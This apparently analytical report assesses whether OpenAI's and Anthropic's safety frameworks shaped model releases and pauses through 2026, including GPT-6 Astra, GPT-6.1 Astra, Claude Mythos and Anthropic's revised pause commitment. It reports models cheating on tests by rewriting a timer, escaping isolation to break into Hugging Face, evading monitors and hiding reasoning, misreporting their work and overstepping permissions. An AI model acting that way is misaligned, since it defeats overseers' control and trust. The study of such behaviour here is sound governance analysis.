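OpenAI responded similarly to the same uncertainty. In its April 2025 system card for the o3 model, OpenAI (2025) said its Safety Advisory Group had found the model below the High threshold in every category, but it expected its models to reach the threshold in biology soon. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI said this was a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

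To provide the safeguards this rating requires, OpenAI added a fast monitor that picks out conversations about biology and a more powerful one that judges whether the answer would be dangerous. It also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up a programme for trusted researchers. The system closely resembles Anthropic's.

In February 2026 OpenAI extended the approach to cybersecurity. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High capability because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. It increased its monitoring and offered vetted security professionals wider access.

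These ratings are good evidence that OpenAI linked its safeguards to its thresholds, but weaker evidence that it would have launched without the safeguards if it had no framework. Anthropic had activated similar protections for biology two months earlier, and OpenAI would have looked careless if it had launched a comparable system without them. Anthropic takes some credit for other companies adopting similar frameworks and, in some cases, similar classifiers. If that is right, part of the apparent effect of OpenAI's framework was due to Anthropic's.

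### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, people involved said that the work was less thorough and short of resources, and that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

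OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. When another reporter asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework.

Some testers had more time than the headlines suggested. The Decoder reported that METR worked with o3 for three weeks before its release and found that the model tried to cheat in about 1–2% of test cases, once by rewriting the timer that measured its speed. *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, an All Global News repost of an article about METR's work, includes a correction that METR had not meant to suggest it had less time with o3 than with o1, an earlier OpenAI model. METR's experience is therefore poor evidence that outside testing shrank between the two models.

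OpenAI's reply is partly convincing. An automated test can cover in an afternoon what used to take people weeks, so a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less testing. But automation does much less to speed up laboratory studies, or the work of experts looking for abilities that nobody thought to test for.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires tests before every covered release but sets no minimum time for them, so the company could shorten its testing without violating the framework. GPT-4's six months of testing came before OpenAI had a framework. Competition had grown in the meantime and may explain the shorter testing, but having a framework did not prevent it.

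OpenAI changed the framework on 15 April, the day before it released o3. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the update for dropping a requirement to test fine-tuned models, according to Fortune. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrow set of examples, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't reveal. Adler called the change a quiet reduction in OpenAI's commitments, though he was glad the company had updated the framework at all. OpenAI continued to test versions of its models that rarely refuse, which shows what a model will do without its safety training but not what an attacker could train it to do.

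### Developers with a late framework or none

There is little evidence about developers without a framework, partly because they also publish less about their safeguards. xAI is the most useful comparison. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 with only a draft framework and no published safety report. In August it issued a final framework and a report on the model. The report described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. The framework may have led to the filters, but critics had attacked xAI over the missing report before then, and that criticism alone could have prompted them.

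Z.ai and Alibaba, which had no published framework in June 2026, release the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. Classifiers on the developer's own computers can't protect such a model, because users can run their own copy without them. Anthropic says in its policy that a model with released weights might never withstand the attacks that ASL-3 requires testers to attempt. To meet the standard, Z.ai or Alibaba would therefore probably have to stop releasing the weights of its most capable models. Anthropic already kept its weights private, so it could meet the standard by adding filters and security controls.

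## Have safety frameworks delayed or stopped a release?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework probably helped to delay one model in 2026, Astra, by at most about four weeks. Developers held back two other models more firmly that year. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale in April, and OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra in September. No published rule clearly required either decision, and Anthropic said its policy did not require it to withhold Mythos. Another strong explanation for the Astra delay is that OpenAI was already slowing its research after its models had broken into another company's systems.

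### Astra's summer

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face. Astra was still in development and was not involved, but OpenAI's response to the incident overlapped with its response to Astra's test results.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident |
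| Between July and mid-August | Stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's | Hugging Face incident |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security | Preparedness Framework |
| 18 August | Said that its largest planned training run was still on hold | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted that run | New safety and security requirements in place |
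| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Preparedness Framework |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with limits on its cyber abilities | Preparedness Framework |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. The large run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for later versions of Astra, so pausing it did not delay the September release.

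OpenAI released Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, got its most advanced hacking abilities, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026).

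### What the framework required

The version of the framework in force that August dated from April 2025, well before the decision. In it, OpenAI wrote that "Critical capabilities require safeguards even during the development of the covered system", whatever its plans for release. OpenAI also asked for extra safeguards on any model it forecast would reach Critical. The rule therefore arguably applied to Astra on 7 August, when OpenAI suspected but had not confirmed that the model was Critical.

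A stricter line in the framework's table of thresholds required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read strictly, this meant stopping all work on Astra until OpenAI had written that standard, but OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. A more lenient reading is that those controls were the standard, so work that met them could continue. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still promising the update.

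Under either reading, OpenAI had to change what it was doing to comply. This is a stronger case than Google's withdrawal from the JEDI bid, because Google's principles allowed it either to bid or to withdraw.

OpenAI also cited its framework at the time. It reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August and published it the next day, along with a list of the measures it was taking. The first news report, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, gave the framework as the reason for slowing development and quoted a White House official who said that OpenAI had told the administration about its plans to delay the release. The speed is some evidence that the framework mattered. Because the threshold already existed, staff did not have to argue about whether a high score on a hacking test called for a response.

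### The pull of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's own account helps separate the framework's effects from the incident's. On 1 September, OpenAI attributed the two-week training pause to the incident and said it had used the time to isolate its training systems better and expand its monitoring. It attributes other steps to the finding about Astra. OpenAI says that from 7 August it monitored every use of Astra with tools, whereas its new rules otherwise covered only training and evaluation. It also applied its strictest security to all Astra work, though on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the more secure systems.

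According to Forlini, a spokesperson told reporters on 1 September that Astra was some weeks late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company had then taken extra time to make sure the launch was safe.

The finding about Astra delayed the release by at most 27 days, from 7 August to 3 September. It probably caused less delay than that, because staff spent part of those weeks finishing work that the incident had started. Earlier in the week of the announcement, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

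Even without a framework, OpenAI would have known that a weaker model had just taken part in a break-in and that Astra had a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Launching on the original schedule would have been reckless, so a delay was likely anyway. Like the single delay in the opening example, this one is weak evidence that the framework matters.

The framework had less effect before July. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the break-in, was rated High for cybersecurity, and the framework called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour when such models were used internally on a large scale. Nobody was monitoring the unreleased model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what that model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*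 (2026). A test may not count as large-scale internal use, so the lack of monitoring may not have broken the framework's rules. But it suggests that OpenAI took its rule about Critical models so seriously in August partly because of the July break-in.

The framework probably affected the terms of the delay more than the decision to delay. Because of it, Astra got tighter controls than other models, and OpenAI had a reason to tell the public within a day.

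### Were Astra's safeguards good enough?

Before release, the framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI had not set a numerical threshold for this, and its test results were mixed.

Some test results were encouraging. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with prohibited cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About one request in twelve still got past Astra itself, so OpenAI also relies on filters, monitoring and limits on access. In another test, inspired by the July incident, an agent given a nearly impossible hacking exercise could cheat by attacking the systems around it. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra did not try it in any.

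The results on monitoring were worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI pointed out that the tests were mostly artificial and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules.

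Under the framework, a reviewer who worried most about monitoring could have asked for more time, while one who gave more weight to Astra's behaviour could have approved the launch. OpenAI announced the Critical rating and its approval of the safeguards on the same day, so on the public record Astra was never a confirmed Critical model without sufficient safeguards. OpenAI decided when to make the finding that its strictest rule depended on, as Anthropic did in the dispute over when it should have reported on Mythos.

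The limits on Astra's hacking abilities fit the framework, which lists restricting access to trusted users as one kind of safeguard. They also serve OpenAI's commercial interests. Forlini reports that the company sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, and early access is a reasonable way to attract governments and infrastructure companies.

### Which standard did GPT-6.1 Astra fail?

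OpenAI planned to launch Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it said it would not release the model. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's original report, says the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that, compared with its predecessor, it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

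Jain described a trade-off between staying within bounds and avoiding "laziness". Suppose a user asks an AI agent to tidy a shared folder, but the agent isn't allowed to open some of the files. It could give up, which would be lazy, or look for another way in, which the user never authorised. Training that rewards finished work can encourage both persistence and overstepping. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models, and someone at OpenAI had to decide how much overstepping to accept in return.

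Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, but did not say which document the bar came from. It may have come from the Preparedness Framework, which allows staff to argue that a High or Critical model is safe because it follows instructions reliably and shows "sufficiently minimal" signs of misbehaviour such as deception. Astra was Critical, so a more capable successor probably was too, and OpenAI could have rejected the new model on these grounds. But the framework sets no threshold for either criterion.

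OpenAI had published more detail about its tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. One group of tests covers obeying restrictions, such as accepting an automatic reviewer's decision to block an action. Another covers deceiving users, for example about coding work. These match the two faults that Jain described. Outsiders could therefore have known, weeks before the decision, what kind of behaviour OpenAI was measuring.

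Jain's comparison with the previous model implies a rule that a new model must not be clearly worse than the last one on these tests. OpenAI does not appear to have published that rule beforehand. The closest thing in its September documents is an alignment check that models like Astra had to pass before staff could use them. That check governs internal use, but OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 at public release.

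On the day it dropped the model, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for training its most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Aviation and nuclear power companies already write them. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules.

So the subject of the standard was public, but the threshold for failing it was not. Staff seem to have acted on a shared expectation of how a responsible developer behaves before the company had fully written it down. Finnemore and Sikkink would recognise that expectation as a norm. The episode is weak evidence that the published text had an effect, because the text allowed OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 with a few more safeguards.

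The decision had drawbacks for OpenAI. The company has often launched models at its developer conference, and it gave up this launch on the day that Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5. But OpenAI also had reasons to avoid a risky launch that week. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. If OpenAI had released a model that it knew to be more deceptive than the last one, its opponents could have used the test results against it.

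Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision but disliked how OpenAI made it. Jackson (2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*) gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company should not decide whether to release its potentially dangerous product. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, made a similar point and called for independent regulators to monitor and verify safety (BBC report carried in KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*). A regulator would need a pass mark, or at least a written reason for each decision, and OpenAI had published neither for GPT-6.1.

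### Mythos and the rule that did not apply

Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review of a model before most of its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. In testing, Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic announced on 7 April that only selected partners would get the model, and it put a safer version on general sale in June.

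Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the policy, Anthropic had assessed four dangers: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned models, and AI that greatly speeds up research. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low. Anthropic withheld Mythos because of the danger that it would help with cyberattacks, which the four did not include.

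One reading of this is that the framework failed. Anthropic wrote the policy to manage catastrophic risks from its models, yet the policy did not forbid the sale of a model the company considered too dangerous to sell. Less cautious leaders could have put Mythos on general sale in April without breaking a rule. Anthropic was also less confident than for any earlier model that Mythos could not dramatically accelerate AI research, and it admitted that it was relying more and more on subjective judgements.

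The more charitable interpretation is that a framework sets a minimum and Anthropic went beyond it. Mythos passed the assessment for the dangers in the policy, and Anthropic then asked what else could go wrong. No list drawn up in advance will include every danger, so a company that considered only the dangers on its list would be less safe than one that also looked for others.

Both readings accept that the policy did not require the decision, but they differ over what a framework is for. The first is more useful to someone who wants to predict what a company will do or hold it to account, because outsiders can't rely on judgement that leaders are free to withdraw. The omission was also avoidable, since OpenAI's framework already covered cybersecurity. The abilities Anthropic reported in Mythos come close to meeting OpenAI's definition of Critical, which includes developing attacks on unknown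 flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

Anthropic's denial is more credible than most statements about a company's motives, since companies usually like to credit their own promises. But Anthropic had some reason to make it. If it had said the policy required it to withhold Mythos, critics could have demanded the same for the next model with similar skills.

The policy may still have helped indirectly, because people who test models for dangerous abilities every few months are more likely to notice a new one and to have managers who listen. But Anthropic doesn't make this connection in the system card, and its cybersecurity team would probably have noticed what Mythos could do anyway.

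Comparing Mythos with Astra gives a rough test of how much a written rule affects release decisions. Anthropic had no rule about cyberattacks and kept Mythos off general sale from April to June. OpenAI had an explicit rule and began a broad release of Astra two days after confirming the Critical rating. OpenAI had advantages by then, since defenders had spent months fixing flaws that Mythos had found and the company had built up its cyber safeguards over several launches. Still, Anthropic waited longer without a rule, which is hard to explain if written rules are the main reason developers hold models back.

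### Why one company paused in August and the other did not

On 14 August Anthropic published its Risk Report and said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Four days later OpenAI described its own pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a bit of a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public.

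Both companies had recently had models get into outside systems during tests, though Anthropic's models could do so only because the company had accidentally given them internet access. The companies' different decisions were consistent with their frameworks. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, while in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause (see the next section).

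But the companies' situations differed as well as their policies. OpenAI had to rebuild much of its test environment, and it said its monitoring standards had to catch up with its models. Anthropic's error was simpler to correct, and it had been running a model with Mythos's abilities since February, so it had had longer to adapt its safeguards. Even with each other's policies, OpenAI might have paused and Anthropic might not have.

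Anthropic's claim that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary needs some scrutiny. In October, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to pose a higher risk. If METR is right, Anthropic's August decision was reasonable, but the reason for it was weaker than the one Anthropic gave. Anthropic had warned in the Mythos system card that keeping risks low could become a major challenge if its models kept improving quickly.

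Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign and argued that slowing down need not mean a fixed delay. Toner said the important thing is that a company gives itself "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard, whether it chooses to or has to. On that view, Anthropic's decision not to pause could also be correct if it had already met the standard. Outsiders can't easily check whether it had, since Anthropic holds most of the evidence.

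### Investors, staff and governments

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so both had a reason to worry about how a release would look to investors. A delay costs revenue just before an offering, but an accident costs more. Anthropic planned to warn investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report cited in KBC's article. Since a planned offering could make a company hurry or hesitate, it does little to explain why OpenAI paused and Anthropic did not.

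Staff departures are a better explanation for OpenAI's pause. By mid-August, OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and two other senior people who had worked on safety or the company's mission. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without a pause. A framework may also influence a company through the risk of departures, because researchers who believe in a published promise have a clearer reason to leave if the company breaks it. None of those who left OpenAI is on record as giving this reason.

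Government pressure was also growing, but its timing makes it a weak explanation for OpenAI's first steps. Federal officials were developing a voluntary process for reviewing models before release, and they briefed companies on it the same week OpenAI announced its finding about Astra. Many details, including the length of a review, were still missing. OpenAI might have expected a review to delay Astra anyway, in which case it gave up little by announcing a pause.

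Senator Bernie Sanders had also threatened Senate action against AI companies that failed to slow down. According to TechSpot, he did so just over a week before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August. That was probably after the 7 August finding about Astra and certainly after OpenAI restricted its research in July, so the threat could have influenced how OpenAI presented the slowdown but not its decision to begin it.

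The best single explanation for OpenAI's pauses is that staff saw models misbehave. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to pause training that summer. In September, according to Mint, OpenAI again paused training on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions. GPT-6.1 was not one of those models.

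In each of these cases, OpenAI stopped something because of what a model had done. The August pause on Astra work was a response to tests that suggested what a model could do, which is the kind of decision a capability threshold is meant to produce. A company would usually react to an incident anyway, so a framework that works only after one adds little. That makes Astra the more interesting case, even though the delay was short.

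### Karnofsky's forecast

In February 2026, while defending the new version of Anthropic's policy, Holden Karnofsky forecast that no frontier AI company would slow down significantly because of a safety framework. Whether later events have proved him wrong depends on what counts as a significant slowdown and how much of the slowdown must be due to the framework.

Astra's delay was short by most standards. The Critical finding added at most 27 days, and OpenAI kept working on the model throughout. But developers were releasing models very quickly by then. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, perhaps a month after Astra, so a four-week delay was nearly as long as the expected gap between the two releases. OpenAI also wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power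 as the work it monitored.

The evidence on why companies paused training or held back models better supports Karnofsky's forecast. OpenAI attributed its two-week training pause to the incident, and it stopped GPT-6.1 under a standard whose pass mark it had not published. Mythos fits the forecast particularly well, because Anthropic withheld its best model for months and said that its framework was not the reason.

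Astra refutes the forecast if a delay of a few weeks counts and the framework need only be one of the causes. If the framework has to be the main cause of a delay lasting months, the forecast has held in all three cases. The second reading is closer to what people hoped for when companies first promised to pause at dangerous thresholds, and is more useful for judging whether such promises work.

OpenAI has since given reason to think that the forecast could later prove wrong. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), it said that it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements, including safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, "slow the pace of model releases". OpenAI introduced these requirements after the Hugging Face incident, so for now they show a company writing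 down caution it had already learned. A clearer counterexample would be a developer that had suffered no recent incident but still held back a finished model for months because a rule it had already published required it to.

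## What happens to a commitment when keeping it becomes costly?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, before any model had forced it to keep or break that promise. OpenAI reached the threshold with its most demanding requirements that summer while its rule was still in force, interpreted the rule leniently, and announced that it would rewrite its framework. Both frameworks already had clauses that let the company out of its commitments, and both companies publicly explained their decisions. It is therefore hard to tell whether they chose to rewrite the frameworks because the frameworks had failed or because staff took them seriously enough to find them a burden.

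### The exit METR recommended

In its 2023 post introducing responsible scaling policies, METR suggested that developers include an escape clause, because it worried that careful developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. The clause would let a developer continue scaling, meaning building more powerful models, if it believed that its rivals' progress posed unacceptably high risks and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

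Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A company could do all of this without an unbreakable promise.

The exit in METR's advice depended on the company raising an alarm, which would be credible only if the company could show that its models were dangerous. Karnofsky now thinks the advice overestimated how clearly tests would show that danger and how willing governments would be to act.

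### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's policy had an exit of this kind from the first version, and the company widened it in the second. GovAI traces the changes.

| Version | Promise about pausing | When rivals' conduct could change it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready before a model reaches the next level | Only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
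| October 2024 | Do not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | No general promise | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards |

Under the 2024 wording, Anthropic also said that if it ever used the exit clause, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. But the clause was in a footnote, and most people quoted the promise it qualified.

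The two remaining promises to delay are narrow. Both apply only to models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. The first applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the second only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Companies rarely know this much about each other, and Karnofsky expects these promises to do little good or harm. Anthropic also promises to try to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better and costs no more to introduce, but it does not promise to delay a model to do so.

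GovAI describes the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if its rivals raise theirs or if it is well ahead. If its rivals are careless, Anthropic could end up with the same safeguards under either version, but only the old version would have required it to claim an exception.

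### A plan for the company and advice for everyone else

For each dangerous ability, Anthropic now lists what it will do itself and what it thinks every leading developer should do. The two lists nearly match for known chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic already has ASL-3 protections and intends to keep them.

Anthropic's own plans differ from its recommendations for developers on new weapons that could cause far more harm than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. It plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request, but it recommends that developers be able to make a strong case that even a well-funded team of experts could not get significant help from a model or its stolen weights. Meeting that recommendation would probably require security at roughly Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, a level GovAI describes as protection against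 theft by states.

The gap is even wider for models that could automate research. Anthropic recommends that developers show that no employee, whatever their level of access and including the chief executive, could use such a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work, and use AI tools to search those records for suspicious behaviour.

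Anthropic puts its more detailed goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. One is to build a method of attacking its own safeguards that finds more flaws than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments. It promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to lower a goal simply because it can't meet it.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it must say how dangerous its models are in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it finds that risk across the industry is high and goes ahead partly because others are doing so, it must compare itself with its competitors and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible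 Scaling Officer.

These rules keep a milder form of the openness METR proposed. METR wanted a company that kept scaling for competitive reasons to say that its scaling was unsafe. Version 3 lets Anthropic keep scaling if it publishes a long report, which few people outside the field will read as a warning.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that ambiguous test results had left it with only a weak case for asking others to act, while governments, especially the US federal government, had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also argued that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards required at higher levels, citing, for example, RAND's view that Level 5, its highest standard of security, is "currently not possible". Keeping the old policy could therefore have meant stopping while others continued. Anthropic thought this could make the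 world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic could also have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

The claim about impossible safeguards has the least published support. Anthropic had left its higher levels largely undefined, so it was judging the difficulty of requirements it had not yet written. GovAI also equates the next security standard in Anthropic's old policy with Level 4, which is easier to meet than the standard in the RAND example. Karnofsky offers some support, saying that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He adds that he knew of no plausible way to resist state-backed thieves by then without pausing development or restricting the models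 so heavily that the effect would be similar. He was well placed to judge, but outsiders can't check his estimate.

GovAI and Karnofsky disagree about what a pause would have achieved. GovAI thinks it would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted collective action. Karnofsky thinks that without compelling evidence it would have looked like a false alarm, and that competitors not far behind would have treated it as an opportunity. He does think a company should pause alone in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document. That document may guide Anthropic's decisions, but outsiders can't hold the company to it.

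Anthropic changed its policy because of a cost it expected. It conceded in the policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". It is therefore impossible to know whether Anthropic would have kept its promise if that situation had arisen.

### How a heavy penalty affects the findings

Karnofsky reports that there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities and that its safeguards were on track. Staff knew that finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would require a pause or slowdown, which could badly damage the company and, in his view, do the public little good. He felt the pressure himself but doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

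This pressure works even on people who are trying to be honest. Suppose that wrongly treating a dangerous model as safe would cost a company $1 billion in harm, lawsuits and lost trust. If the required safeguards cost $50 million, the company should treat the model as dangerous whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 5%, since 5% of $1 billion is $50 million. If the policy instead requires a pause that costs $600 million, the threshold rises to 60%. A model with a 30% chance of being dangerous would then get the safeguards under the first policy but be treated as safe under the second.

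Staff can weaken a commitment without lying. They can ask for another study, doubt a test that gave an alarming result, or give more weight to one that didn't. These choices are easy to defend when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's record so far fits the pattern of developers keeping commitments when the burden is manageable. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that its model was dangerous, and it later described the cost to its operations as reasonable.

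A lighter penalty should therefore produce more honest findings, which is one of Karnofsky's main arguments for version 3. But each finding then reduces risk by less. Suppose a company has ten dangerous models, and a model gets extra protection only if the company declares it dangerous. Under a strict rule, the company declares three of them and pauses, removing all the risk from those three. Under a mild rule, it declares eight and adds safeguards that halve the risk of each, which removes as much risk as pausing four. The mild rule is better here, but the strict rule would be better if the company declared five models under it.

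The case for the mild rule depends on how badly the strict one would have distorted the findings. Karnofsky's evidence is mixed, because he felt strong pressure but saw it lead to no unreasonable decisions. The pressure would probably have grown as Anthropic's models approached the higher thresholds.

A company could also keep a heavy penalty and let someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. An outside reviewer has much less to lose from an unwelcome finding. In November, for example, METR thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold for automated research. Under version 3, the company still makes that decision itself.

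OpenAI's experience with Astra complicates the theory. The company promptly announced that it could not rule out a Critical finding, even though its framework called for a halt in that case, but it then interpreted that requirement leniently. A company facing a heavy penalty can make an honest finding and then interpret the penalty leniently, so an outsider who looks only for dishonest test results may miss the effect.

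### Were people entitled to rely on the promise?

Critics accuse Anthropic of dropping a promise that others had relied on. GovAI reports that many people thought the commitment to pause was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Several of them now have less confidence in the company's new commitments. Other developers had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. GovAI fears that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

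Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. But he points out that the company could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This defence is weak against someone who read only the headline promise, but stronger against a rival company or a legislator, who could be expected to read the full policy.

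Karnofsky also asks people to judge a revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening a commitment. He says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat it as untouchable. This argument has some force, because companies that can never correct a mistake will promise very little. But if a company drops a promise whenever that seems best on the merits, the promise doesn't change what the company does. Karnofsky does want revising a commitment to be somewhat difficult, but less difficult than he found it. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year.

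Anthropic could have kept the promise and used its exit later. Karnofsky thinks this would have left staff with two incompatible plans, one listing achievable goals and the other listing whatever would make the risk very low. He also doubts that using the exit would have alarmed anyone, and expects that other developers would have learned only that they could scrap such commitments once they became inconvenient. GovAI adds that Anthropic would have had an incentive to argue that its models increased the risk only slightly, even if that was untrue.

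GovAI's verdict is mixed. Its first reaction was rather negative, because it thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. It grew more positive after studying the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, and concluded that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow. It had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But it thinks Anthropic could have made more firm promises, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals, and should push harder for regulation if it believes that one company can't solve the problem alone. One reader of Karnofsky's account had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was more saddened that Karnofsky seemed to be shirking responsibility for getting governments to act.

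The rewriting is good evidence that staff took the policy seriously, since Karnofsky describes the policy as distorting their work every day, and few people would spend a year replacing a text that had no effect on them. It is also the best available evidence that the promise to pause would have failed, because the people who would have had to keep it decided, perhaps two years ahead, that they shouldn't. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it had found manageable and dropped the requirements it thought would be too burdensome.

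### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The main text of OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company change its requirements in response to competitors. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language summary, says the company may adjust them if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework requires OpenAI to first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. OpenAI must then judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It also promises to share information showing that its safeguards are more protective.

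These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which covered a rival that was merely about to pass a threshold. But the promise to stay more protective than the rival adds little protection if the rival has no safeguards, because a single weak filter would satisfy it. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition about overall risk.

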